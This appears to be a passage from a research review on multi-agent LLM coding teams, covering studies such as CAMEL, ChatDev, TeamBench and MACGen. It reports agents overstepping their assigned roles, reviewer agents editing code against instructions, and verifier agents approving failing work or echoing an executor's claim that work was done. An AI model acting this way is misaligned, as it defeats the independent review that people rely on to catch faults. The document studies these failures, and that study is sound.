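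Even reviewers sometimes need more than the narrowest context. Lin's team gave some reviewers the worker's full transcript, some only its output and some only the codebase. Each kind of reviewer missed things, and Cursor ended up using several kinds together.

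## Do agents keep to their assigned roles?

Taking editing tools away from a reviewer agent only makes sense if the agent might ignore a written instruction to leave the code alone. Since 2023, researchers have recorded agents straying from their roles at rates from under 2% to over 80%, depending on what they count. Far fewer studies examine whether this damages the software.

### Role flipping in CAMEL

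In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 work through a task together with no human guiding them. One copy played a user who gave instructions, and the other played an assistant who carried them out. In the paper's main example, a stock trader instructs a Python programmer, and they build a trading bot.

Sometimes the assistant agent began giving orders and the user agent followed them, which Li and colleagues call role flipping. They also saw assistants promise work ("I will...") without doing it, as well as the repeated instructions and endless exchanges that Hong and colleagues designed MetaGPT to avoid.

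To keep agents in their roles, Li and colleagues give each one a long opening prompt. They call this inception prompting because the agents prompt each other from then on. The assistant's prompt tells the model never to forget which of the two agents it is, and adds, "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The assistant has to start each message with "Solution" and end by asking for the next request, while the user agent has to start with "Instruction". Li and colleagues advise against letting the assistant ask questions, since that can contribute to role flipping.

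CAMEL backs up its prompt with software that ends the conversation if the assistant gives an instruction. This enforces the assistant's role, but crudely, because it also abandons the task.

The paper doesn't report how often agents flipped roles with or without the prompt, so readers cannot tell how well the prompt worked. Its main comparison measures answer quality. People preferred CAMEL's solution to a single GPT-3.5 reply in 76.3% of 453 judgements and the single reply in 10.4%. But GPT-4 had first condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution, and it did not rework the single replies. The comparison also did not include conversations without roles.

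*Under the Surface* (2024), a study of machine-generated data, counts role flips in CAMEL-style conversations by searching for the format words. An assistant's message is a flip if it contains "Instruction:" but not "Solution:", and an interruption if it contains neither. This method takes little computation and is repeatable, but it would miss an assistant that took over the project under the heading "Solution:".

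### Role failures in MAST

Cemri and colleagues coded failures in transcripts from seven frameworks. Their taxonomy, MAST, groups 14 kinds of failure under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. Kim and colleagues note that all seven frameworks direct their agents through prompts.

Failures coded as disobeyed role specifications made up 1.5% of all the failures found. That figure is not the chance that an agent leaves its role, since it would fall if the same agents overstepped just as often but also repeated more steps or lost more of their history.

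The figure also depends on which label an annotator picks. When Kim and colleagues matched their own detectors to MAST, a reviewer agent editing the programmer's code fitted three entries: disobeying the role, disobeying the task, and ignoring another agent's input. Some role violations in MAST may therefore be labelled as other failures.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the MAST transcripts come only from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. For agents that have different owners and keep private information, the paper describes some failures that MAST doesn't include. Others, such as "scope distortion" in delegated work, are more pronounced forms of failures that MAST does include.

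Cemri and colleagues also tried to reduce failures by improving role specifications and changing the architecture of some systems, then compared the failures before and after. They highlight a 15.6% gain for ChatDev. Because the interventions covered architecture as well as roles, that gain can't be attributed to clearer roles alone. They concluded that simple fixes were not enough to make the systems reliable.

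### Two executives in ChatDev

Zhou and colleagues report a far higher rate of overstepping in ChatDev. On 500 test cases, agents overstepped their roles in 46.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and in 43.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The overstepping happens mostly at the start, when the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer discuss the requirements.

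A case counts as a violation if an agent steps outside its role at least once in ten turns, so a small rate per turn becomes a large rate per case. If a pair of agents did this on 6% of turns, independently each time, then $1 - 0.94^{10}$, or 46%, of ten-turn conversations would contain a violation. So the 46% in ChatDev and the 1.5% in MAST could both be right, because the ChatDev figure is a share of conversations and the MAST figure is a share of failures.

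The measured rate of overstepping also depends on formatting. ChatDev's agents end a discussion with a marker word. Zhou and colleagues report one rate that counts only correctly formatted markers and another that also counts badly formatted ones. For the untrained Qwen model, these rates are 46.4% and 67.0%.

#### How the role-clarity score works

To compare an agent's messages with the role descriptions, the role-clarity score first converts both into lists of numbers, as ChatDev's consistency measure does. Then it measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between agent *i*'s messages and role *j*'s description, and turns each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1:

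$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the shares. If every agent wrote only in its own role, each would have a share of 1 for its own description and 0 for the others, which is the identity matrix *I*. The score measures how far the actual matrix *P* is from that ideal:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert P - I \rVert_F}$$

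The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

Take two agents, with invented similarities and $\tau = 0.1$:

| | Similarity to chief executive's role | Similarity to product officer's role | Share for own role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's messages | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Product officer's messages | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

The chief executive's share is 0.27 below perfect, and the product officer's is 0.05 below. Each shortfall appears twice in $P - I$, once under the agent's own role and once under the other's, so the norm is about 0.39 and the score is 0.72.

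If both agents' messages matched both descriptions equally well, every share would be 0.5, the norm would be 1 and the score would be 0.5. A score of 0.5 for a pair of agents therefore means that they are indistinguishable by this measure. The untrained Llama pair scored 0.501 and the Qwen pair 0.533.

#### What training changed

Zhou and colleagues collected conversations from ChatDev and kept only those in which both executives had stuck to their roles and format. They fine-tuned the two agents on these conversations, with an extra term in the training objective that rewards role clarity. Overstepping fell from 46.4% to 8.4% with Qwen and from 43.4% to 0.2% with Llama, and the clarity scores rose to 0.91 with Qwen and 0.85 with Llama.

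Nearly all of the fall in overstepping came from training on good examples, and the extra term contributed little. When Zhou and colleagues trained on the same examples without the term, overstepping still dropped to 10.6% for Qwen and to zero for Llama, but the clarity scores stayed at 0.52 and 0.53. This is also evidence against using the score to measure behaviour, since Llama's executives stopped overstepping while their score barely differed from that of two indistinguishable agents.

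One likely reason is that the model being trained also produces the numbers that represent its messages, so training can raise the score by changing those numbers without changing the content of the messages.

The software improved much less than the role-keeping did. On ChatDev's set of software requests, overstepping fell from 81% of cases to 16% with Qwen and from 62% to zero with Llama. The abstract's "task success rate" rose from 0.677 to 0.691 with Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 with Llama. That rate is an average of completeness, executability and consistency, so 0.691 doesn't mean that 69% of the programs worked. Executability with Qwen fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.6%.

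In the original ChatDev paper, Qian and colleagues multiply these three measures, which makes the gains look larger. By that method, Qwen goes from 0.24 to 0.27 and Llama from 0.19 to 0.26. Llama's improvement is worthwhile by either calculation. But the training also taught both executives to produce well-formed decisions, and clearer requirements could improve a program whether or not any agent had overstepped its role before.

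### Agents that repeat each other

An agent can also lose its role by agreeing too much. *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) studied a Designer and a Programmer building a Fibonacci-based mathematical game in C, in 12 pairings drawn from seven open models. *What are you talking about*, a summary by the same researchers, warns that high scores on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how closely texts match, can mislead. In mismatched pairs, especially a reasoning model with a simpler one, a high score was a warning sign of "semantic echoing".

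This example is a single small program, so it is weak evidence of how often echoing occurs in real projects. It adds to the doubts about judging roles by similarity between texts, because a programmer agent that writes like a programmer would do well on the clarity score whether or not its code ran.

*Echoing* reports more than 2,500 conversations between agents outside programming, in three transactional settings and one advisory one. Agents abandoned their roles and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of cases, depending on the model and the setting. Advanced reasoning models still did so in 32.8% of cases, and more reasoning effort did not reduce the rate. The worry for a software team is that a reviewer could mirror the programmer, in which case its review would not be an independent check on the code.

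### TeamBench: the same roles with and without locks

None of these studies compares a written role with an enforced one. Kim and colleagues do, using a team of three whose permissions come from the operating system:

| | Full requirements | Short brief | Code | Run commands | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reads | Reads | No access | No | No |
| Executor | No access | Reads | Reads and edits | Yes | No |
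| Verifier | Reads | No access | Reads | No | Writes |

The executor writes the code without seeing the full requirements, so the planner has to send it the relevant details in messages. The verifier, the team's reviewer, can compare the code with the requirements and read the executor's test logs, but it cannot run tests. An agent that tries to use a tool it doesn't have gets a permission error.

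TeamBench has 851 task templates. About 650 come from bug reports in open-source projects. Kim and colleagues wrote another 161 themselves, placing critical constraints only in the full requirements. A script grades each result, giving a partial score for the share of checks satisfied and a pass only if all of them succeed.

#### Enforcement changed behaviour but not the pass rate

For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues ran 25 tasks with models from three families. In the prompt-only version, the three agents shared the same tools and one message history, and differed only in their instructions. The enforced version separated both the tools and the message histories. A third version enforced the tool permissions but kept the shared message history.

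| Set-up | Runs | Pass rate | Turns that broke a role rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 150 | 42.7% | 6.4% |
| Enforced | 148 | 40.5% | 6.2% |
| Enforced, shared history | 102 | 48.0% | 8.9% |

Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only prompts defined the roles and 72 times when the roles were enforced. The attempts under enforcement failed. The share of turns that broke a rule still hardly changed, because executors did the planner's job more often (416 times, up from 261). An executor that cannot see the requirements probably has to work out much of the plan itself, so enforcement seems to have shifted part of the overstepping from verifiers to executors.

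The difference in pass rates is well within what chance would produce, but enforcement may still affect the code. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the study could easily miss a real difference of five points.

The third version comes about as close as any of these experiments to measuring role contamination through a shared history. Its agents had the same permissions as the enforced team but could read each other's conversation, and they broke role rules on 8.9% of turns, compared with 6.2% for the enforced team. However, a quota problem with Gemini-3 Flash prevented 48 of the 150 planned runs, so the two groups contain different mixes of models. The third version's high pass rate also falls from 48.0% to 32.7% if the missing runs are counted as failures, and Kim and colleagues treat this version as inconclusive.

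#### Reviewers that approve failing work

A verifier can stay strictly within its role and still do the job badly. Kim and colleagues tried every way of assigning three models to the three roles and ran each combination on 25 tasks, three times over. In 1,083 runs the verifier gave a verdict that they could compare with the grader's:

| | Grader passed the work | Grader failed the work |
|---|---|---|
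| Verifier approved | 285 | 384 |
| Verifier rejected | 20 | 394 |

Verifiers approved 49.4% of the failing submissions and rejected only 6.6% of the passing ones. About 28% of all these submissions were passing, compared with 43% of the approved ones, so an approved submission was still more likely to fail than to pass. By contrast, 95% of rejections were correct.

Approval of failing work varied widely by model, from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Kim and colleagues found that Haiku often approved work without inspecting the executor's evidence, while Gemini tended to repeat the executor's claim that the work was complete. This repetition is a form of the echoing seen between the Designer and the Programmer.

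The 49.4% false-approval rate may be an upper estimate. A further 942 runs ended without a verdict because of harness errors, time-outs or verifiers that never finished. Counting these as rejections of failing work lowers the rate to 22.3%, but that is generous to the verifiers, since a missing verdict doesn't help anyone decide whether to ship. If missing verdicts count as verifier failures instead, verifiers failed in 66.5% of all runs. The grader can also be wrong. On the 57 tasks whose grading passed an audit, verifiers approved 38.7% of failing work.

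The verifier's job was hard because it had to judge code it could not run. Human verifiers were no stricter, approving the result in all 11 sessions where people filled the three roles. When Kim and colleagues regraded the work, none of the 11 results passed every check, although they could not fully reproduce one of the tests and some results may have deserved a pass. Participants rarely blamed missed verification for their problems, which the paper's main text counts in people's favour over models, but people who have just approved faulty work are unlikely to name their own approval as the cause. A verifier that can run the program, like the evaluator in Anthropic's harness, might do better than either the human or the model verifiers.

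#### Where the team helped and where it hurt

Kim and colleagues also measured what each role adds. They ran 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role and compared the full team with a single agent that had all the permissions. The team's average partial score was 0.5 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

Removing the verifier raised the team's score by 5.5 points, partly because the verifier was Gemini-3 Flash, the most lenient of the three models tested in that role. Adding the planner raised the score by 2.4 points, mostly on hard tasks whose requirements contained rules the executor couldn't guess. Much of the planner's information seems to get lost. Its messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The true loss is smaller, since an executor can follow a requirement without repeating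 its wording.

The average gain was small because the team gained on some tasks and lost on others. Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks into five equal groups by the single agent's score. The team gained 15.7 points in the group where the single agent did worst and 8.8 in the next group, but lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points in the other three.

The paper describes one task where the team helped and one where it hurt. In the first, a project in Python, Go and Node would not build because its tools expected different file layouts, and only the requirements named the correct one. The single agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part and scored 0.45. The team's planner extracted the instruction, the executor followed it, the verifier rejected two broken attempts, and the team scored 1.00. In the second, a real bug in Django, the verifier reviewed a patch that would have improved the score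 but asked for an extra safeguard. The executor then overcorrected and broke one of the original tests.

The Django case also doesn't fit Kim and colleagues' explanation that the verifier's edits caused the losses on easy tasks, because the verifier had no write access in this experiment. Its feedback must have caused the damage by sending the executor back to change work that was nearly right.

Part of the split would appear even if the team added nothing, because the paper sorts tasks by the single agent's score and then subtracts that same score from the team's. A task can land in the bottom group because the single agent had an unlucky run, and any second attempt will then tend to do better, even one by the same agent. Lucky runs have the opposite effect in the top group. TeamBench results are noisy enough for this to matter, since 28.9% of them changed between seeds when Kim and colleagues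 repeated their tests of different model combinations. Running the single agent twice, sorting tasks by one run and comparing the team with the other would remove the problem.

A wider test of 13 models on 90 tasks shows a similar pattern, in which the models that did badly alone gained most from a team. It also includes a single agent that never sees the full requirements, and its results are odd:

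| Model | Single agent, full requirements | Single agent, no full requirements | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 25.6% |

Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher in the team than alone, the largest gain of any model, but it gained just as much when it worked alone without access to the requirements. GPT-5.4 and Haiku did better alone without the requirements than in a team with them. Extra information shouldn't hurt an agent this much, so something about the single-agent set-up probably handicapped these models. If so, much of the team's apparent advantage comes from a weak baseline. For Opus 4.7, the baseline with the requirements looks sound, and the team beat it by about two points.

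Two other findings are more favourable to teams. On 28 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, telling the single agent to plan first or to work in two passes did not close its five-point gap with the team. On five exploratory tasks in which the planner had a specialist tool, such as a security scanner, the team averaged 60.6% and the single agent 36.7%. The planner's value in these tasks seems to come from its tool, since the same team scored 44.9% without the tool's analysis.

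### Whether the software suffers

So far, the evidence that overstepping harms the code is weak. Training ChatDev's executives to stay in role removed most of their overstepping and changed the quality score by 0.01 to 0.06. In TeamBench, verifiers restricted only by their prompts made 184 more attempts to edit the code than verifiers whose restrictions were enforced, but their teams passed about as often. This makes sense if overstepping sometimes helps. For example, a reviewer that moves the tennis club's overlap check from the browser to the database improves the site, even though it disobeys its instructions.

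The club would also lose an independent review of the final version, because the reviewer that rewrote the check also certifies it, even though the log shows that a review took place. Where mistakes have serious consequences, that loss can matter more than a slightly higher pass rate. AutoGen's Safeguard, for instance, is useful as a check on unsafe code only if it didn't write the code. Enforcing roles guarantees that whoever approved the code didn't write it, but not that the approval is reliable. When verifiers approve between a fifth and a half of failing work, the guarantee mainly helps people trace how a fault got through.

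A larger version of the TeamBench comparison would test the effect on code properly. Detecting a five-point difference between pass rates near 40% would take roughly 1,500 runs for each set-up, about ten times what Kim and colleagues had, though running both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number. The study should also record, for every takeover, whether the edit turned a failing check into a passing one or the reverse, because counts of attempted edits don't show whether the reviewer fixed the code or broke it.

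Testing for contamination needs a different experiment, because a lone agent has no boundary to cross. Researchers could plant a known mistake in the planning stage, such as the argument for checking overlaps in the browser, and then have three agents separately review the finished code: the agent that did the planning, a fresh agent with the full history, and a fresh agent with only the code and the requirements. All three would use the same model and the same number of calls. If the third caught the mistake much more often than the second, the history would be the cause. If the second also caught it more often than the first, a separate reviewer would have some value even with the full history.

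## Do role instructions improve the result?

An agent can follow its role perfectly without producing better software. Testing whether role text helps requires keeping the agents, the order of work and the number of calls fixed, and changing only what each agent reads about its identity and duties. MetaGPT's ablation removed whole agents, so it can't isolate the effect of role text. Few experiments come close to this design, and the most careful of them used mathematics and science problems instead of code.

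### Analyst, coder and tester

The early evidence favoured roles. In *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (2023), Dong, Jiang and colleagues built a software team from three copies of GPT-3.5. An analyst breaks the request into subtasks and writes a plan, a coder writes the program, and a tester reports its faults. The tester reads the program and predicts how tests would go, without running the code. The coder then revises the program, and the exchange continues until the tester finds no faults or the agents reach a limit of four interactions. Each agent's opening prompt describes the team, the agent's role and duties, and the user's request.

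The team raised GPT-3.5's pass@1 on HumanEval from 57.3% to 74.4%, and GPT-4's from 67.7% to 90.2%. For the ablation, Dong and colleagues used a harder version of the benchmark, in which the model gets only a description in words, without the function's signature or any examples:

| Set-up (GPT-3.5) | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Coder alone | 45.1% |
| Coder and analyst | 54.9% |
| Coder and tester | 56.8% |
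| All three | 63.5% |
| Same three stages, role-playing text removed | 60.0% |
| Same three stages, role-playing text included | 64.4% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the role text. They cover 160 problems instead of 164 because the experiment used four as worked examples in other prompts. The model solved 60.0% of the problems when told to analyse, then code, then test. Casting it as an analyst, a coder and a tester added 4.4 points, or seven problems, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Roughly three quarters of the team's gain over the lone coder therefore came from the stages, which a single agent could also follow.

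Extra calls to the model don't by themselves explain the gain. On the easier version of the benchmark, Dong and colleagues told a single GPT-3.5 to "please improve this code" up to ten times, and its score fell from 57.3% to 55.5%. The model kept changing code that already handled edge cases correctly. A plan and a specific list of faults evidently guided it better than a general request to improve.

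Dong and colleagues think role-playing works by narrowing the range of likely responses, which draws out abilities the model already has. That would be consistent with role instructions adding a small gain to a good procedure.

### ChatDev's paired roles

The strongest result in favour of role instructions comes from ChatDev. Its workflow, the chat chain, divides design, coding and testing into five subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask, one as instructor and the other as assistant. They also have job roles, such as chief technology officer and programmer, or reviewer and programmer. They talk until they agree, reach ten rounds, or make two revisions in a row that leave the code unchanged. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, so a reviewer doesn't see the designers' conversation.

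ChatDev also tells the assistant to ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a library, before it answers. Qian and colleagues call this communicative dehallucination. The two agents briefly swap roles, with the assistant asking and the instructor answering, which CAMEL had advised against.

The ablation used GPT-3.5 and removed one part at a time.

| Version of ChatDev | Executability | Quality |
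|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 0.395 |
| Without requests for detail | 84% | 0.309 |
| Stopped after the first draft of the code | 77% | 0.251 |
| Without roles in the system prompts | 58% | 0.221 |

Deleting the roles lowered the quality score more than skipping every stage after the first draft. The role-free version still scored higher than GPT-Engineer or MetaGPT in the same paper, so the workflow had some value without the roles.

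Qian and colleagues' reading of the dialogues suggests that the role text they deleted contained instructions about the product as well as job titles. The programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. The reviewer's role included an instruction to look carefully for bugs, and without it the reviewer's comments became vague and led to few changes. A user could probably get a graphical interface from a single agent by asking for one.

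This doesn't fully explain the drop in executability, since a command-line program should be at least as easy to start as a graphical one. Perhaps vaguer reviews left more crashes unfixed. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the characters, the experiment would need another version with the same instructions but no characters to play.

### Job titles, procedures and tools

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tests that kind of separation on data science. One GPT-4o-mini agent writes a program that trains a predictive model on a public dataset, and the score depends on the quality of the predictions. The agent works either without a title or as a "Data Scientist", "Researcher", "Data Analyst" or "Engineer". Other versions add a written procedure of the kind an expert would follow, or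 a tool that reports column types, the number of distinct values and missing entries.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the four classification datasets. The two right-hand columns are for the agent without a title.

| Dataset | No title | Four job titles | Expert procedure | Data tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8–35.0 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
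| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.0–65.8 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

The role titles had almost no effect on the scores. Several scores match to the first decimal place across all five versions, which suggests that the model wrote much the same program whatever its title. Asking the model to make its own plan first didn't help either. The expert procedure, which included no title, raised three of the four scores a great deal. The data tool helped on WiFi, where the model apparently lacked facts about the data, but hurt on EU-IT, where Orogat and colleagues think the tool's report steered the model towards columns it couldn't use well.

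This result is weakened by the fact that each configuration ran once, on one small model. The procedure's Yelp scores, 96 without a title and 100 with any of the four titles, are also suspiciously high for a program that predicts star ratings. One of the 184 input columns may reveal the rating, in which case the procedure only taught the model to find it. The finding about titles doesn't depend on whether that happened.

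A role title could still matter more in a team, where it affects how agents treat one another. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* describes teams that had to agree on how to label passages of text. Mixing neutral, assertive and empathetic personas delayed agreement in four of the six models but did not robustly improve accuracy, and single agents did as well as the teams or better in most conditions.

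Results from question answering are more favorable to role instructions. In *RoleFlow*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) used questions that require combining facts from several articles. They trained a model to assemble a chain of agents for each question and to revise the chain after a failed check, for instance by adding a fact checker. When an agent is added, another model writes its instructions.

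A control experiment kept each added specialist's name and place in the chain but replaced its instructions with "You are a helpful assistant supporting the reasoning chain".

| F1 score | No specialists | Generic specialists | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.3 | 50.5 | 55.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 30.6 | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| MuSiQue | 16.3 | 35.1 | 42.1 |

The generic specialists kept between half and three quarters of the benefit, so much of a specialist's contribution comes from adding a step that reads the earlier answers and tries again. The tailored instructions added another four to seven points, more than the job titles added in data science, probably because the instructions spell out what to do as well as who is doing it.

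Ge and colleagues ran this control only on question answering. On code, removing the ability to add specialists lowered scores by 2.4 points on MBPP and 4.4 on HumanEval, much less than the 10 to 26 points on question answering, so the step and its wording together contributed less.

### Deleting the roles from a working team

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of role text. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who counted overstepping in ChatDev.) In it, a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all running on the same model, work as a team on problems from competition mathematics and college science. Each agent takes one turn per cycle, with at most six cycles per problem.

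When the reviewer approves an answer, the harness sends it to an evaluator, a separate model that is given the correct answer. The evaluator either accepts the answer, which ends the run, or rejects it and writes a hint for fixing it. The evaluator is instructed not to reveal the solution in the hint. If the reviewer does not approve the answer, the evaluator does not receive it, and the agents spend the next cycle talking only to each other.

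In the version with roles, the planner breaks the problem down but must not compute or state an answer, the executor carries out the plan, and the reviewer criticises the result. In the role-free version, all three agents get the same prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." The prompt also asks each agent for its current best answer and whether to submit it. The third agent still decides on submission. The order of turns, number of calls, shared history and evaluator stay the same.

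Yang and colleagues ran three open models on competition problems: Google's gemma-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss on 1,600 each, and Meta's Llama 3.3 on 400. They also ran gemma-4 and gpt-oss on 574 science problems.

#### The first answer

The role instructions did divide the work. With roles, all three agents stated a final answer in at most 12% of first cycles on the mathematics problems with every model. Without roles, they did so in at least 85%, so the team became three solvers working one after another. Most of the change came from the planner, which seldom answered when its instructions forbade it. Some of it came from the wording of the role-free prompt, under which every agent was asked for an answer.

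The first answer was no worse without the division of labour. The share of problems answered correctly on the first submission was the same with and without roles for gemma-4, about the same for Llama 3.3, and five percentage points higher without roles for gpt-oss. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss, whose answers vary more between attempts, benefits from extra attempts, but they didn't test this.

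Dividing the work has no obvious benefit here, because the same model fills every role and a competition problem fits easily into one context. The planner also has no information that the executor lacks, whereas TeamBench's planner could read requirements that its executor could not.

#### After a wrong answer

The role-free team recovered from wrong first answers more often than the role-based team in all five combinations of model and subject. On the mathematics problems, gemma-4's role-free team eventually corrected 60.9% of the runs that had started with a wrong answer, and its role-based team corrected 22.2%. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, the role-free team alone corrected 89 and the role-based team alone corrected 4. Overall accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them.

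According to the submission logs, this happened because the reviewer kept withholding approval. In runs that began with a wrong answer, gemma-4's role-based team submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for the role-free team. In 84 of its 316 such runs, the role-based team submitted nothing, so it never got a hint.

One instruction barred the reviewer from approving an answer in the cycle right after a failure, but this applied to only 19% of its refusals. In later cycles where it was allowed to approve, the reviewer still refused 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the role-free team. An agent told to criticise will probably keep finding things to criticise. TeamBench's reviewers mostly made the opposite mistake and approved failing work, so a reviewer's prompt and model can make it either too strict or too lenient.

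Yang and colleagues then kept every word of the role prompts but overrode the reviewer, so that the team's answer went to the evaluator in every cycle. On 400 problems with gemma-4, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. The role-free team recovered 54.9% on the same problems, a difference that chance could easily explain. The agents could therefore still fix their mistakes under the role prompts, which had mainly kept the team from getting the information it needed to do so.

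This was a single run with one model. A second analysis, which cut the role-free runs short so that both teams had the same number of verdicts, also found almost no difference (0.9 points in favour of roles, with a margin of error that includes zero). That check is weak because if the role-based team got only one verdict and it was a failure, the shortened role-free run also ends in failure, and the two tie automatically.

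#### An ablation that removes too much

Studies that delete role prompts can also delete feedback by accident, because many systems insert feedback into an agent's role prompt. Yang and colleagues reproduced this mistake on purpose. Without roles or the evaluator's feedback, gemma-4's team recovered only 5.1% of the time. It usually failed by repeating the same wrong answer. The team with roles recovered 22.2% of the time, which makes roles look strongly beneficial. But when the feedback was restored with no other change, the team without roles recovered 60.9% of the time, reversing the conclusion.

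ChatDev's ablation may have a milder version of this problem, because its role text included instructions about the product as well as job titles.

#### Enforcing the roles

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite, enforcing the roles through fixed message formats. The planner's format had no field for an answer, and the reviewer could accept the executor's answer but not write its own. No planner then stated a final answer in a first cycle, but a model judge still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of the first cycles it examined. The format did not prevent the planner from working out the answer.

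Teams with an enforced handoff format submitted more often, and Llama 3.3's recovery rate rose from 1.4% to 13.9%. But between 8% and 17% of their runs, depending on the model, failed because an agent kept producing messages that broke the format. Counting these runs, accuracy changed by -2.3 points for gemma-4, -0.5 for gpt-oss and +1.8 for Llama 3.3, and only the loss for gemma-4 was statistically significant. Excluding them would have shown significant gains for all three models. Results for teams with strict handoff formats can therefore depend on how a study counts runs that never finish.

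#### How far this carries to software

The tasks were mathematics and science questions with one correct answer, and the evaluator had access to that answer. Both facts favour the team that submits most. A pass ends the run, so a team never loses a right answer by revising it, and a failed submission only uses up a cycle. The comparison in which both teams had feedback was not in the original plan, and Yang and colleagues label it exploratory.

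Software teams rarely have such an evaluator. For the tennis club, the nearest equivalent would be a test that sends two simultaneous bookings for the same court and reports which part of the program let both through. Running that test on every draft would be better than having a reviewer send drafts back unrun. If the engineer wrote the only tests, a pass is much weaker evidence, and a cautious reviewer may be worth the delay. The same applies before a release to real customers, which is like a submission but with serious consequences if something is wrong.

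### Security roles in MACGen

Roles look better when the job has two goals that pull against each other. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, study code that has to work and also resist attack. Asking a model to write secure code often produces code that is safer but broken. MACGen splits the work among four agents:

1. A planner writes a step-by-step plan for what the program must do.
2. A coder writes a draft from the plan.
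3. A security advisor looks for risks in the task and the draft. If it finds any, it searches a library of published security standards and writes guidelines for this particular program, then checks that they don't conflict with the required behaviour.
4. The coder writes the final version, and a reviewer checks function and security separately, with up to two rounds of corrections.

On CWEval, a set of 119 programming tasks in five languages that each test for one known type of weakness, Yu and colleagues tried the agents in different combinations with GPT-4o:

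| Agents added to the coder | Works | Secure | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 53.9% | 50.4% |
| Planner | 84.9% | 57.8% | 54.6% |
| Reviewer | 80.7% | 71.2% | 62.2% |
| Planner and reviewer | 84.9% | 71.6% | 65.5% |
| Security advisor | 73.9% | 77.1% | 66.4% |
| All three | 79.8% | 79.3% | 70.6% |

The full team made the code much more secure and lost only one working program out of 119. The advisor on its own improved security the most but broke eight programs, and adding the planner fixed most of them.

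The experiment removes agents rather than role text, so each row also changes the number of calls and the information available. Without the advisor's library of standards, the full team's combined score falls to 62.2%, the same as the coder and reviewer scored without an advisor. The library accounts for a good part of the advisor's value, much as the written procedure did in the data science experiment.

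With newer models, the evidence is mixed on how much the team adds beyond the security knowledge alone. On BaxBench, a benchmark of 392 server programs, MACGen with Claude Sonnet 5 raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 42.4% to 61.2%. CodeGuarder, which only adds retrieved security knowledge to the prompt, reached 58.9%. With GPT-5.1, MACGen reached 51.5% and the best retrieval-only method reached 42.3%, so the team itself seems to have helped.

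MACGen's advantage mostly disappears on ordinary tasks. On HumanEval, it scored within about three points of a direct prompt for five of the six models tested. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, gained 17.6 points.

#### A case of role contamination

MACGen also gives one of the few direct examples of role contamination in code review. In an earlier design, a security critic and a functionality critic shared one conversation. A program failed because it looked up the real path of a file that did not exist yet, and the call returned nothing. The functionality critic should have caught this, but after reading the security critic's comments it wrote about security too, and the bug remained.

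In MACGen, each agent receives only the finished plan, guidelines or code from the agents before it. Yu and colleagues compared this with a version in which every agent also sees the earlier agents' reasoning. The restricted version did better on both benchmarks with both models tested, and the largest gain was 20.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini on CWEval.

The direction of the effect fits the argument for limited contexts, but that largest figure needs checking. It would put the shared-context team at 46.2%, exactly the score of GPT-4o-mini with a direct prompt and no team. Either sharing the reasoning removed the entire benefit of using four agents, or the figure comes from comparing MACGen with the wrong baseline.

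### Planning, critique and repair on HumanEval

*How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) studies the analyst, coder and tester again, this time with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It adds a debugger, which runs the program on the example tests and asks the model to repair it if they fail. Six combinations of these agents each wrote a program for each of the 164 HumanEval problems with each model, for 1,968 programs in total.

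GPT-4o with the debugger had the best pass@1 score, 92.1%, with or without an analyst. The same two set-ups also tied for first place when run on GPT-4o-mini. The worst score, 84.2%, came from the analyst, coder and tester on GPT-4o-mini. Planning and critique had raised GPT-3.5's score by 18 points, but they did not make these models more accurate. An earlier study that Ashrafi also worked on tested the same six set-ups on 19 models and found that adding an analyst and a tester generally reduced accuracy.

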